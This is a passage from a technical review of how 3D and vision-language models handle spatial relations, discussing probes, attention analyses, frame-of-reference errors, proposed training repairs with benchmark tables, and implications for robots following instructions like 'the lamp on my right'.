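A model without the scene scores 0% by design, because it always answers E and the test contains only questions paired with the right room. The other scores show that the tokens carry information about the room and that the language model can learn to use it.

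The scores don't show how well the model can tell whether a question matches the room. Once the model has ruled out E, it can presumably still answer about 90% of the questions from their wording. A score of 76.3% would then mean that it wrongly chose E for about 15% of the matching rooms. The test has no mismatches, so how often the model would notice one is unknown. Noticing one also requires little geometry. If the question mentions a bathtub and the tokens come from an office, the model only has to recognise that the office has no bathtub.

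Li and colleagues expect models that encode separate objects to share LL3DA's weakness, but they didn't run these experiments on any such model. The best evidence about these models comes from an analysis of LEO.

### What LEO attends to

Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the objects given to LEO, so the first token might represent the bed in one run and a bin in the next. They then measured LEO's attention, or how much its answers drew on each object token, averaged over all layers. LEO attended most to the first few tokens, whatever objects they represented.

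This pattern is called an attention sink, and text-only language models show it too. Attention weights must add up to one, so when a model isn't using the objects at some step, the weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first tokens. A sink can therefore be a sign that LEO isn't using the objects, rather than the cause.

Zhang and colleagues then masked some of the tokens and measured the share of correct answers. The ScanReQA column gives this share for single questions, not for the linked sets of four.

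| Tokens masked | ScanQA | ScanReQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.5% | 28.5% |
| the first few, where attention gathers | 31.8% | 28.4% |
| the objects that the spatial relation involves | 26.5% | 26.3% |

Masking the sinks raised the ScanQA score by 2.3 points, which Zhang and colleagues take as a hint that sinks may hinder reasoning. But it did not improve the score on ScanReQA, where every question is about a spatial relation. Moving attention away from the sinks is therefore unlikely to fix confusion between left and right.

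The last row is more informative. If the model loses both the bed and the lamp, it should rarely be able to answer that the lamp is to the right of the bed, except by guessing. LEO still kept about nine-tenths of its score. Zhang and colleagues describe these tokens as necessary for reasoning. The drop does show that LEO uses them a little, but most of its correct answers didn't require them.

The drop may also be small because LEO combines information across objects before passing them to the language model, so the wardrobe's token may still contain information about a masked bed. Masking the same number of unrelated objects would provide a baseline, and removing the bed from the point cloud would remove that leftover information too. All the differences are between 0 and 3 points and come from a single model released in 2023.

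LEO's attention to the relevant objects was also higher when it answered correctly. Large, easily recognised objects could both receive more attention and make questions easier to answer, so the higher attention may not have caused the correct answers.

Token order affects other 3D models as well. *Pts3D-LLM* trained its video version with the patches in a new random order each time. The average score fell from 101.1 to 97.0, although every patch kept its room coordinates. The language model evidently gets some of its information about the room from the order of the patches, and the coordinates don't fully make up for losing it.

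### Reading LEO's object tokens as words

A language model's final layer turns a vector into a score for each word in its vocabulary, with higher scores for words that are more likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers. For the token representing a lamp, it shows which words the token's vector resembles at each layer.

Zhang and colleagues found that LEO's object vectors often resemble words for the object in the early layers and again in the late ones. They illustrate two kinds of failure. In one case, LEO attended to the right object, a wardrobe, but the wardrobe's vector resembled the word "door". In the other, the object's vector matched the right word, but LEO attended more to irrelevant objects.

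These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either failure is. The method is also better at revealing what an object is than where it is, because no single word means "one metre to the right of the bed". LEO's lamp vector could resemble "lamp" in every layer and still no longer encode the lamp's position.

### Geometry that the model holds but doesn't use

Probing can test for positions directly. The most thorough probing has been on image-based models, and suggests that depth information usually survives the link. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered rooms with two objects and asked models which was closer to the camera. Nearer objects usually appear lower in a picture, but in one set of 500 scenes the nearer object appeared higher. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.8% of these correctly, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

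Their probe averages the tokens that cover each object, subtracts one average from the other, and predicts from the difference which object is closer. In the same set of scenes, it was right 99.0% of the time. They also tested it on scenes where height and size gave no clue to depth. Its accuracy rose from 74.0% before the link to 99.7% after it, so the link had made depth order easier to read.

In Gemma-4-12B, the same kind of probe scored 62.5% before the link and 66.0% after it, but close to 100% after the language model's first layer. That layer can work only with what it receives, so the information must have passed through the link in a form the probe couldn't decode. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information has been lost.

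Different probes can also give results that seem to conflict for the same model. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports that the depth of individual patches is easy to read when the patches enter Qwen3-VL's language model, but that the error is twelve times larger in the final layer. Zou and Marttinen could read the order of two objects in every layer with over 97% accuracy. Both results can be true because ordering two objects takes far less precision than giving the depth of every patch.

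To test whether Qwen3-VL-8B could use the depth information it held, Zou and Marttinen strengthened that signal. They shifted the tokens of the object that the probe identified as closer in the direction associated with "closer", shifted the other object's tokens in the opposite direction, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, whereas shifts in random directions gave 41.5%. Evidently, the later layers can use depth when the signal is strong enough, but the object's height in the picture normally outweighs it.

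The result doesn't hold for every model. InternVL3-38B improved only from 24.2% to 32.2%. On real photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 5.6 points and Gemma-4-31B lost 5.6. On the depth questions of CV-Bench, a general benchmark, the change lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%.

Probes can also mislead by picking up clues from the question. If the question mentions a ceiling lamp and a rug, a probe can tell which is higher without the picture. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) warns against relying on probes alone. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe could read which of two objects was higher with 94.1% accuracy, while the model answered 58.5% of such two-choice questions correctly. Before concluding that the model knows the answer and fails to use it, researchers need to check that the probe's information comes from the picture. Zou and Marttinen checked this by replacing photographs with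 plain grey images, and their probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%.

A counting task shows a similar gap. In an October 2026 experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked for the number of blocks of each colour. The model got every count right for 3.0% of the objects, while a probe on the tokens entering the language model did so for 65.0%, so the encoder and the link had preserved the information. When the researchers laid the same blocks flat as separate tiles, the model got every count right 52.4% of the time. It can therefore count colours fairly well when no block hides another and it doesn't have to combine two views.

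The gap between 65.0% and 3.0% exaggerates the language model's weakness, though, because the probe had trained on 800 examples of this task and the model on none. The language model reached 68.6% after it was fine-tuned on the same 800 objects with the encoder unchanged. This is better evidence than the probe because it shows that the language model can learn to use these tokens. But the task only tests counting, and a model that counts every block correctly could still confuse A's right with B's.

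### Swapping in the wrong geometry

Some developers give image-based models extra tokens that describe the geometry of the scene. *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often ignore these tokens and rely on appearance instead. *GeoReader* (2026) tests for this by altering the tokens, using 1,050 questions about scenes pictured from several positions:

| Model and condition | Correct answers out of 1,050 |
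|---|---|
| GeoReader, correct camera geometry | 937 |
| GeoReader, geometry blanked | 811 |
| GeoReader, camera poses assigned to the wrong pictures | 663 |
| 3DThinker, normal | 658 |
| 3DThinker, geometric tokens blanked | 660 |

GeoReader performs worse with wrong poses than with missing ones, so its answers must depend on what the tokens contain. Blanking 3DThinker's geometric tokens doesn't change its score, although the available version had completed only the first of its two training stages.

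Swapping in a wrong pose is more informative than only blanking the pose, because a blank pose is an unfamiliar input, and a model that uses the wrong pose will give a predictably wrong answer. In the bedroom, if a model is given A's question with B's heading, its answer should change from the lamp at (3,2) to the lamp at (1,2).

### Coordinates and headings as text

When a language model receives positions and the viewer's heading as text, its errors can't come from an encoder or its link to the language model. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) gave models the coordinates of a viewer and a target, along with the direction the viewer faced. The models had to say where the target was from the viewer's position or relative to another object.

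The score is the number of correct direction words divided by the number of distinct direction words in the answer and the reference combined. If the reference is "in front and to the left", the answer "in front" scores 50%.

| Language model | Relative to the viewer | Relative to another object |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 93.0 |
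| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 87.2 | 81.8 |

The smaller models often treated the viewer as facing +y, as on an ordinary graph. In one example the viewer faces −y, like B, and the model correctly places −x on the right but then places objects with a smaller x on the left. That is correct for A's heading, so this model would choose A's lamp for B even with perfect information about the room.

Scores in the last column partly depend on a choice of convention. When the target stood between the viewer and the other object, many models described it as "behind" that object, while the correct answer in the key is "in front". "Behind" is correct if the other object faces the same way as the viewer, and Hausa speakers usually use it for such arrangements. These answers aren't necessarily geometric mistakes.

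These results matter for 3D language models because many are built on small language models. LEO uses Vicuna-7B, which is about the size of the Llama model in the table, and might work out the wrong side even if its tokens preserved every position. Small models can improve with training, though. Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly doubled Llama's score on directions relative to the viewer. LEO's training on short answers includes few worked steps.

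Coordinates reveal a different weakness in the strongest models. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) uses rendered scenes in which the picture is misleading for half of the statements. In one scene, the question is whether a cube fits through a gap between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so it fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it didn't. Given a map of the scene from above, all three answered correctly.

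The table shows accuracy over 600 statements, with the three strongest models at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Picture | Coordinates as text, no picture | Coordinates and exact definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70% | 56% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 55% | – |

The definitions specify, for example, how closely an object must line up with two others to count as "between" them. With these definitions, the three strongest models make almost no errors, so their difficulty is in working out the layout from the picture.

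Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above. Their maps mostly kept the order of objects in depth but made the depth distances too short. GPT-5.5's maps had 61% of the true ratio of depth to width, exactly what it would get by copying positions from the picture. Opus 5.5 reached 83%.

Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Maverick do no better when given coordinates than when given pictures, so they have trouble with the geometry as well. Smaller Qwen3-VL models also lose information between their internal features and their output. A probe could read each object's position on the ground from the internal features of the 4B and 8B versions about as well as from exact pixel measurements, but the maps these models produced kept only 25% and 31% of the true ratio, respectively.

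All the relations in *CueClash* can be judged from the camera's viewpoint, without working out anyone's left or right. The models' near-perfect scores with coordinates therefore don't show that they can switch from the camera's viewpoint to another. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 100 on the viewer task is better evidence of that ability.

### The best-supported explanation for each type of model

The best-supported explanation for LL3DA's errors is that its language model does not use the scene information it receives. Its ScanQA score holds up when all of the encoder's output is removed, and training on 3D-RDQA shows that a similar model can use scene tokens when the task requires them. The cause is probably training questions that can be answered without scene information.

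Ignored tokens are also the most likely explanation for LEO's errors, but the evidence is weaker. Masking the relevant objects lowers its performance only slightly, and removing the description of the observer barely lowers it at all. Weak geometry may be a second cause that can't be detected while LEO makes so little use of the room. For models like Video-3D LLM, there is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

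Smaller open image-based models seem to have two problems. Depth information reaches the language model, but it often relies on misleading cues instead. Many of these models also fail when given the coordinates as text. The strongest image-based models can do the geometry but lose accuracy mainly in recovering the layout from the picture.

LEO's separate token for the agent's position and heading would allow a more direct test. In the bedroom, a researcher could leave out the written description of the observer, keep the question's wording fixed, and change that token from A's pose to B's. If LEO chose the same lamp both times, the heading would not be affecting its answer. If it switched lamps but chose the wrong one each time, it would be using the heading but reversing the directions.

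## Repairing the failure and checking the repair

Each explanation for a model's errors suggests a repair. If the model guesses from the wording, training should make guessing less rewarding. If it uses the wrong frame of reference, converting the room's coordinates to the right one should help. If it lacks geometry, adding geometry should help. A repair therefore also tests the supposed cause. But a score can rise for reasons unrelated to that cause, so it matters which questions improved and which got worse.

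### Giving less weight to answers a blind model can guess

Ma and colleagues try to correct text shortcuts during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the model's surprise at each token of the correct answer, which is −ln p if the model gives that token probability p. They multiply this surprise by a weight:

weight = blind model's surprise / current model's surprise without the scene

loss = weight × current model's surprise with the scene

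The blind model is trained beforehand and then kept fixed. The current model, which is still being trained, processes every answer both with the scene and without it.

Take the question "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?" and suppose the answer is a single token. With invented probabilities, the calculation for a room with a TV and a room with a blackboard is as follows:

| | Answer "TV" | Answer "blackboard" |
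|---|---|---|
| blind model: probability (surprise) | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.02 (3.91) |
| current model without the scene | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.10 (2.30) |
| weight | 0.15 | 1.70 |
| current model with the scene | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.30 (1.20) |
| loss | 0.08 | 2.05 |

Without the weights, "blackboard" would contribute a little over twice as much loss as "TV". With them, it contributes 26 times as much, so training concentrates on rooms that break the usual pattern.

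However, the weights don't always favour such rooms. If the current model becomes exactly as good as the blind model at guessing from text, the two surprises are equal and every token has a weight of 1.

Training can also lower the loss without improving the model's answers. The loss equals the blind model's fixed surprise, multiplied by the current model's surprise with the scene and divided by its surprise without the scene. It therefore falls when the model answers better with the scene, but also when the model gets worse at guessing without it. If the current model's text-only probability for "blackboard" fell from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss would halve even if the answer with the scene did not improve. This can happen only if the training updates account for the model's effect on the weight. Ma and colleagues make that assumption in their appendix, where they treat part of the loss as a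 constant.

The results are refined exact match, in percent:

| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-Scene on Real-3DQA | 22.1 | 33.9 |
| Chat-Scene on SQA3D | 57.2 | 48.9 |
| LEO on Real-3DQA | 19.1 | 29.3 |
| LEO on SQA3D | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| LEO on filtered ScanQA | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| LEO on ScanQA | 32.3 | 31.3 |

Chat-Scene and LEO both gain at least 10 points on Real-3DQA. On the full SQA3D, both now score lower than their blind copies, which reached 51.4% (Chat-Scene) and 50.6% (LEO).

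Ma and colleagues conclude that the score dropped because the retrained model relied less on shortcuts to guess answers, not because its 3D understanding weakened. After the retraining, 591 of Chat-Scene's correct answers became wrong. Of these, 441 were on questions that the filter had removed from Real-3DQA, and the blind copy had answered 413 of the 591 correctly.

These shares are weaker evidence than they seem. By the published scores, about 84% of Chat-Scene's correct answers were on the removed questions, so if it lost correct answers at random, about 84% of the losses would be there, compared with the actual 75%. The blind copy had also answered between 62% and 79% of the questions Chat-Scene got right, so a 70% share among the losses is consistent with random loss. On Real-3DQA, the retrained model lost 150 of roughly 330 correct answers and gained about 325 new ones. A second run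 of ordinary fine-tuning would also change some answers, and comparing the two runs would show how many of these changes come from the new loss function.

The gain on Real-3DQA may also have another explanation. The filter removed many questions whose usual answer is correct, so a model that learns to avoid usual answers will score higher on the rest even if it ignores the room. Chat-Scene's score on the removed questions fell from about 83% to 60%, which fits this explanation. One test would be to save the weights from this training run, use them to train a blind copy, and see whether that copy also improves on Real-3DQA. Ma and colleagues report that the retrained models pay more attention to scene tokens, but this doesn't show that the answers depend on those tokens.

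Zhao and colleagues applied the same loss to SceneCOT and tested it on UNICORNS, their benchmark of misleading and unanswerable questions. The model scored 68.4% on the challenge questions and 71.2% on the answerable controls, compared with 68.6% and 79.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,650 examples. UNICORNS mostly tests whether a model gives the right kind of response, so the lack of improvement on its challenge questions doesn't contradict the gain on Real-3DQA. But the loss again lowered the score on ordinary questions, this time with a different model and dataset.

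### Rewarding the right kind of response

A model that names the colour of a unicorn that isn't in the scene has to learn when not to answer directly. Zhao and colleagues propose HORN, a method that teaches this with reinforcement learning. SceneCOT, already fine-tuned on the 1,650 UNICORNS examples, generates six responses to each question, and training makes the responses that score better on two rewards more likely.

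The task reward ranks the six responses. Responses of the wrong kind get zero. Among the rest, factually correct responses rank above incorrect ones. A closer match to the evidence breaks ties, followed by better format. Each response of the right kind gets (r − 1)/5, where r is its rank counted from the bottom.

The obligation reward depends on the category of question:

- If a question is ambiguous, a response that asks which object is meant or mentions several gets 1, a denial that the object exists gets 0, and anything else gets 0.5.
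- If the scan doesn't show the answer, expressing uncertainty gets 1, a denial such as "there is no…" gets 0, and most other responses get 0.3.
- If the question assumes something false, rejecting the assumption gets 1, opening with "yes" gets 0, and anything else gets 0.4.

HORN subtracts the group's average from each reward and adds the results, with the obligation reward counting for a quarter. Suppose someone asks "Where is the lamp?" in the bedroom, which has two:

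| Response | How many of the six | Task reward | Obligation reward | Combined, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are two lamps. Which one?" | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.58 |
| "There are three lamps. Which one?" | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.28 |
| "Next to the bed." | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.44 |
| "There is no lamp." | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.57 |

The response with the wrong count still scores above average, so training makes it more likely. In the published failures on ambiguous questions, HORN asks for clarification but miscounts the candidates.

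Rewards for clarifying and declining could also teach the model to do so when it should simply answer. To prevent this, HORN adds a small amount of ordinary training on an answerable question to each update on a challenge question. The table shows the effect of each part, in percent:

| SceneCOT | Challenges | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning only | 68.6 | 79.2 |
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 78.1 |
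| HORN without the obligation reward | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| HORN without the answerable questions | 77.1 | 68.5 |
| HORN | 75.1 | 79.3 |

HORN outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.1 points, well above the variation of about 1 point between training runs. Most of this lead disappears without the obligation reward. On GPT4Scene, the lead is only 1 point (44.2% against 43.2%), which could be chance.

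The training and test questions come from different rooms but from the same eight categories, and the rewards contain rules written for each category. The result therefore shows that SceneCOT can apply these rules in new rooms, but not that it recognises missing evidence in general. Training on seven categories and testing on the eighth would be a better check.

Results on street scans give some idea of how far the training transfers. Zhao and colleagues wrote questions of the same eight kinds about KITTI-360, a set of outdoor scans recorded from a car. HORN passed 19.4% of the challenges, far below its 75.1% indoors, and the released SceneCOT passed 6.9%. HORN also scored only 45.5% on the answerable outdoor questions, so it probably fails partly because it recognises outdoor objects badly.

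A test with edited scans gives better evidence that HORN responds to what is in the room. Zhao and colleagues edited scans so that the correct response changed while the question stayed the same. For example, they removed one of two chairs, so that a question about the chair's colour no longer needed clarification. A model that always asks for clarification would get either the original or the edited scan wrong. HORN got both right in 70.3% of pairs, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 41.8% for fine-tuning alone.

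The reported number of pairs is 1,820, but the published pass rates for the original scans, the edited scans and the pairs are all multiples of 1/91, so there may have been only 91 different pairs. HORN would then have passed 64 pairs, compared with 56 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 38 for fine-tuning alone. Its lead over fine-tuning alone is more convincing.

Fine-tuning on 1,650 examples, before any reinforcement learning, produced the largest improvement, raising SceneCOT's challenge score from 39.1% to 68.6%. This supports the view that models answer unanswerable questions largely because their training seldom included any. UNICORNS doesn't test left and right, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning helps with those directions.

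### Converting the room to another frame

*Allocentric Perceiver* tackles the wrong frame of reference by taking the conversion out of the model's hands. Wang and colleagues designed it for image-based models, and it needs no training:

1. The language model lists the objects in the question, and a detector finds them in the picture.
2. A depth estimator converts their pixels into 3D points, which give each object a centre.
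3. The system places the origin at the object or person whose viewpoint the question uses, and works out which way it faces. For people it uses a head-pose estimator, and for other objects it takes a vote over several prompts to the model. For "standing at the table facing the door", it uses the line from the table to the door.
4. It subtracts the origin from every centre and rotates the result so that the axes point right, down and forward.
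5. The model answers from these coordinates as text, without the picture.

In the bedroom, someone sitting against the headboard looks towards A, so their heading is (0,−1) and their right is (−1,0). The lamp at (1,2) is offset from the bed by (−1,0), which puts it 1 metre to the sitter's right. The other lamp's offset along the same rightward axis is −1, so the language model only has to read the sign to tell that this lamp is on the left.

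Wang and colleagues tested this on tasks from ViewSpatial-Bench and 3DSRBench. The table gives average accuracy in percent, before and after adding the system:

| Model | Another person's or object's frame | Camera's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.9 → 41.3 | 52.3 → 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.9 → 46.7 | 54.6 → 61.7 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 39.6 → 50.3 | 58.9 → 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.8 → 50.8 | 52.3 → 60.6 |
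| guessing | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Accuracy improves more in the other frames than in the camera's, as expected if the frame was the problem. But it also improves in the camera's frame, so some of the benefit comes from simply having 3D positions. Giving the models the same coordinates in the camera's frame, and then asking about another frame, would separate the two effects.

Many errors remain after the conversion. One task asks where an object is for someone standing at a second object and facing a third. The person's heading can be calculated from the centres of the second and third objects, without judging which way either object faces. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 37.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the remaining errors on this task must come from finding the objects, placing them in space or turning the coordinates into an answer.

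Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about what is to an object's left rose from 35.2% to 51.3%, about the 50% expected from guessing. The conversion seems to have removed a bias towards the picture's left without making the answers reliable. GPT-4o reached 66.3% on the same questions.

A 3D language model already has the positions that Allocentric Perceiver must estimate, so it mainly needs the heading. PoseAlign applies a similar rotation for the observer, while with Nanri and colleagues' viewpoint token, the model must learn the rotation itself.

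Chen and colleagues instead train a model, AlloEgo-VLM, to describe both frames. Its answers include which way each object faces and how the two objects are arranged, both from the viewer's side and from the reference object's side. The team corrected 500 examples by hand, fine-tuned a model on them, and used it to generate more. After several rounds of checking and retraining, they had about 4,000 examples.

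They then tested the model in the same simulated-robot trials as Qwen2.5-VL, with ten trials for each arrangement. In these trials, "the plant right of the sofa" meant the plant on the sofa's own right.

| Reference object | Successes with Qwen2.5-VL | Successes with AlloEgo-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| table, which has no front | 10 | 10 |
| sofa facing the robot | 0 | 10 |
| chair facing the robot | 2 | 10 |
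| person facing the robot | 2 | 4 |
| chair facing left | 10 | 8 |
| wheelchair facing away | 10 | 5 |
| total out of 60 | 34 | 47 |

All of the improvement came from objects and people facing the robot, where successes rose from 4 to 24 out of 30. For the chair facing left and the wheelchair facing away, successes fell from 20 to 13 out of 20. The wheelchair's right is also the robot's right, so a model that described either frame correctly would succeed. Chen and colleagues suggest that some viewing angles hide the cues that show which way the wheelchair faces. If so, orientation would be the next thing to repair, because a model can't reliably use an object's frame until it can identify the object's front.

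The scoring also counts the object's own right as correct when an instruction doesn't specify a frame. A person who meant their own right would be sent to the wrong plant. When the instruction said "from your perspective", AlloEgo-VLM succeeded in 82% of trials, the same as the original Qwen2.5-VL when its prompt defined the frames.

### Adding geometry, as an input or only in training

Lin and colleagues built Qwen-3D around codes for each token's position in the room. They also measured what each part of the design contributes, using ScanRefer phrases from 50 rooms and the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version:

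| Version of Qwen-3D | Acc@0.5 on ScanRefer, in percent |
|---|---|
| full model | 53.5 |
| ordinary picture-position codes instead of room positions | 53.2 |
| a simpler version of the room-position codes | 49.9 |
| only one special token passed from the language model to the decoder | 39.7 |
| pretrained image-and-language model not fine-tuned | 37.0 |
| each token can draw only on earlier tokens | 36.4 |

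Room-position codes add only 0.3 points over picture-position codes, while letting all scene and text tokens attend to one another adds 17. If each token can attend only to earlier tokens and the scene comes first, the model processes the scene without using the phrase "right of the bed". The larger gain comes from connecting the words to the scene, so a lack of position information was apparently not the main obstacle.

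This doesn't prove that the codes are useless for left and right. Many ScanRefer phrases also give an object's colour or shape, and the decoder that marks the target may still have had room coordinates in the version with picture codes. Repeating the comparison on phrases that depend only on direction would show whether the codes help with left and right.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues, in *3D-IDE*, withheld the 3D inputs from a trained Video-3D LLM:

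| Test | With 3D inputs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| describing an object (Scan2Cap, CIDEr) | 83.8 | 31.5 |
| locating an object (ScanRefer, Acc@0.25) | 58.1 | 53.7 |
| locating any number of objects (Multi3DRefer, F1) | 58.0 | 46.0 |

They conclude that the model relies too heavily on its 3D inputs and falls to the level of an untrained image-based model when they are removed. This holds on Scan2Cap, where the image-based model scored 31.0. But Scan2Cap uses coordinates to specify which object to describe, so without 3D inputs the model may be unable to identify the object. On ScanRefer, removing the 3D inputs lowered the model's score by only 4.4 points. Removing an input after training also exaggerates the loss, as it did for LEO.

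Zhang and colleagues' own model, 3D-IDE, uses depth during training but needs only ordinary video afterwards. During training, a small extra network predicts the depth of every pixel from the same image tokens that the language model receives. This network is deliberately weak, so the image encoder has to make depth easy to read from its tokens. Further training terms reward agreement between neighbouring frames and similarity to the features of an existing 3D model. They discard the extra network after training and report up to 6.36% higher accuracy in locating objects and 55% faster answers, so the approach is attractive for devices without a depth camera. But making depth readable repairs only the encoder. Qwen3-VL-8B already had readable depth in its tokens and still chose the wrong object when a misleading cue in the picture was stronger.

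VLM-IE3D also needs only video, but it computes geometry every time it answers. In *3D-Aware VLMs with Implicit and Explicit Geometries*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of token to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One kind comes from the internal features of a network that reconstructs scenes from video, and the other from that network's depth maps. In a test of object detection in short videos, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 30.9 to 34.7 with the depth maps, 40.5 with the internal features, and 42.8 with both.

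Its scores on VSI-Bench show which spatial abilities benefit. VG LLM, an earlier model, uses only the internal features of a reconstruction network.

| VSI-Bench score | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VG LLM | VLM-IE3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| counting objects | 24.3 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| room size | 22.6 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| relative distance | 38.3 | 44.6 | 47.7 |
| relative direction | 41.6 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| average of all eight tasks | 30.6 | 47.3 | 47.6 |

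Scores for counting and room size improve greatly, but the direction score rises by 3.5 points and is no better than VG LLM's. If missing geometry were the main cause of direction errors, better geometry should have reduced them more.

Even the large gains may not come from geometry, because VLM-IE3D and VG LLM were also trained on nearly 300,000 further examples, many of them spatial questions. Brown and colleagues raised the VSI-Bench average of a model that received no visual input by 18 points by training it on the text of similar questions, and more than half of the counting answers are "2". Comparing VLM-IE3D with a copy trained on the same examples but without geometry tokens would show how much those tokens contribute.

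### Is a larger or newer model enough?

Among models of the same generation, increasing size alone has done little to improve scores on direction. In the VSI-Bench results that Li and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-VL's average score rises from 30.6 with 3 billion parameters to 37.0 with 72 billion, but its score on relative direction falls from 41.6 to 37.0. InternVL2's direction score rises only from 30.7 with 8 billion parameters to 32.2 with 40 billion.

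Newer models do better, although published comparisons don't yet cover the latest ones. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported averages of 46.1% for GPT-5-mini and 41.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that use another person's or object's frame of reference. Both scored above 60% on tasks that use the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.8% without Allocentric Perceiver and 50.8% with it on the tasks that use another frame, so the conversion helped more than moving to either newer model. On All-Angles Bench, people still scored about 22 points higher than the best model.

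These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 are accurate when given coordinates as text, so they can do much of the calculation that Allocentric Perceiver did for GPT-4o. They still lack an accurate layout of the scene, which a scan provides. Many 3D language models still use language models with about 7 billion parameters, so combining a scan with a much stronger language model may improve them more than another position code would.

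### Four checks before accepting a repair

A higher score on the benchmark that motivated a repair is not enough. Four further tests would rule out most of the other explanations:

1. **Repair a blind copy too.** Give it the same new examples, weights or rewards, but no scene. If it improves as much as the full model, the repair taught better guessing. HORN passes a weaker version of this test, in which Zhao and colleagues removed the scene only after training. All their fine-tuned versions of SceneCOT then scored about 33% on the challenges.

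2. **Turn the observer.** Ask each question at four headings and count how often all four answers are right. A model with 29.3% accuracy, like the reweighted LEO on Real-3DQA, would get all four right on only 0.7% of questions if its answers were independent. A model that had learned to use the heading should do far better than that. Ma and colleagues built such a test but give no rotation scores for their retrained models, so it is unknown whether reweighting helps with viewpoints.

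3. **Change the rooms and the equipment.** The specialised network UniVLG drops from 63.5% on ScanRefer to 32.3% on the ScanNet++ rooms, a far larger loss than Lin and colleagues found for Qwen-3D. The test should also include a type of question that the repair never covered.

4. **Ask ordinary questions again.** These should include the easy ones, because the black rectangle on a wall usually is a TV and a useful model should say so. Reweighting costs Chat-Scene 8.3 points on SQA3D, while HORN keeps SceneCOT's score on the controls. Qwen-3D loses 2.2 points on RealWorldQA, a test with ordinary photographs, compared with the model it builds on.

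Each comparison also needs a second run of the original training with a different random seed. Without it, nobody can tell how many of Chat-Scene's 591 lost answers would have changed anyway.

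## What the failures mean for robots acting on instructions

Most of the tests so far end with an answer or a marked object. A robot then has to pick something up, so using the wrong frame of reference can send it across the room to the wrong object and perhaps cause damage. Unlike a model that receives a finished scan, a robot can move to see behind things, and it tracks its own camera pose, so the pose doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards, as in PoseRecover. Even with these advantages, it still has to work out whose left or right the speaker means.

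### "Bring me the lamp on my right"

A stands at (2,0), faces the bed and says this to a robot. "My" makes A the anchor, so A's position matters as well as A's heading. The step from A to the lamp at (3,2) is (1,2), and its dot product with A's right, (1,0), is +1, so that lamp is on A's right. The dot product for the lamp at (1,2) is −1, so that lamp is on A's left. A therefore means the lamp at (3,2), which A knows about although the wardrobe blocks A's view of it.

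The robot needs to know A's heading more precisely here than for "the lamp to the right of the bed". The lamp is only 27 degrees to the right of A's straight ahead, so if the robot judges A to face more than 27 degrees too far left, it will place both lamps on A's right. If it errs that far to the right, it will place neither lamp there. For "right of the bed", only an error of more than 90 degrees would swap the lamps. On ViewSpatial-Bench, image-based models were on average no better than guessing at which way a person was looking relative to the camera, so it would be safer to get A's heading from a specialised head-pose estimator.

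If the robot waits close beside A and faces the same way, its right matches A's right, but the wardrobe hides the target lamp from it too. It can look up the lamp in a stored scan or drive round to B's side. From there it sees both lamps, but its right is now A's left, so the lamp on its right is the one at (1,2). The robot therefore has to record A's heading in room coordinates before it moves.

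| Where the error enters | What the robot does | What A gets |
|---|---|---|
| frame | stands on B's side and uses its own right | lamp at (1,2) |
| heading | judges A to face 40 degrees too far left | either lamp |
| hidden target | stays beside A and considers only the lamp it sees | lamp at (1,2) |
| moving | drives to B's side and works out "right" again from there | lamp at (1,2) |
| asking | picks a lamp although A has turned and both now fit | either lamp |
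| control | chooses the right lamp and drops it | no lamp |

Five of these errors can bring A the wrong lamp, so a count of successful deliveries wouldn't tell a developer what to repair.

In an example of the frame error from *SpatialCraft* (2026), the agent follows a written procedure that recognises only two frames, the camera's and a person's. The question is which side a floor lamp is on for someone sitting on the sofa and facing the coffee table. The agent finds no person in the picture, so it uses the camera's frame and answers "left", but the lamp is on the right. The diagnosis is that the procedure also needs an object's frame, which the agent can get by estimating which way the sofa faces.

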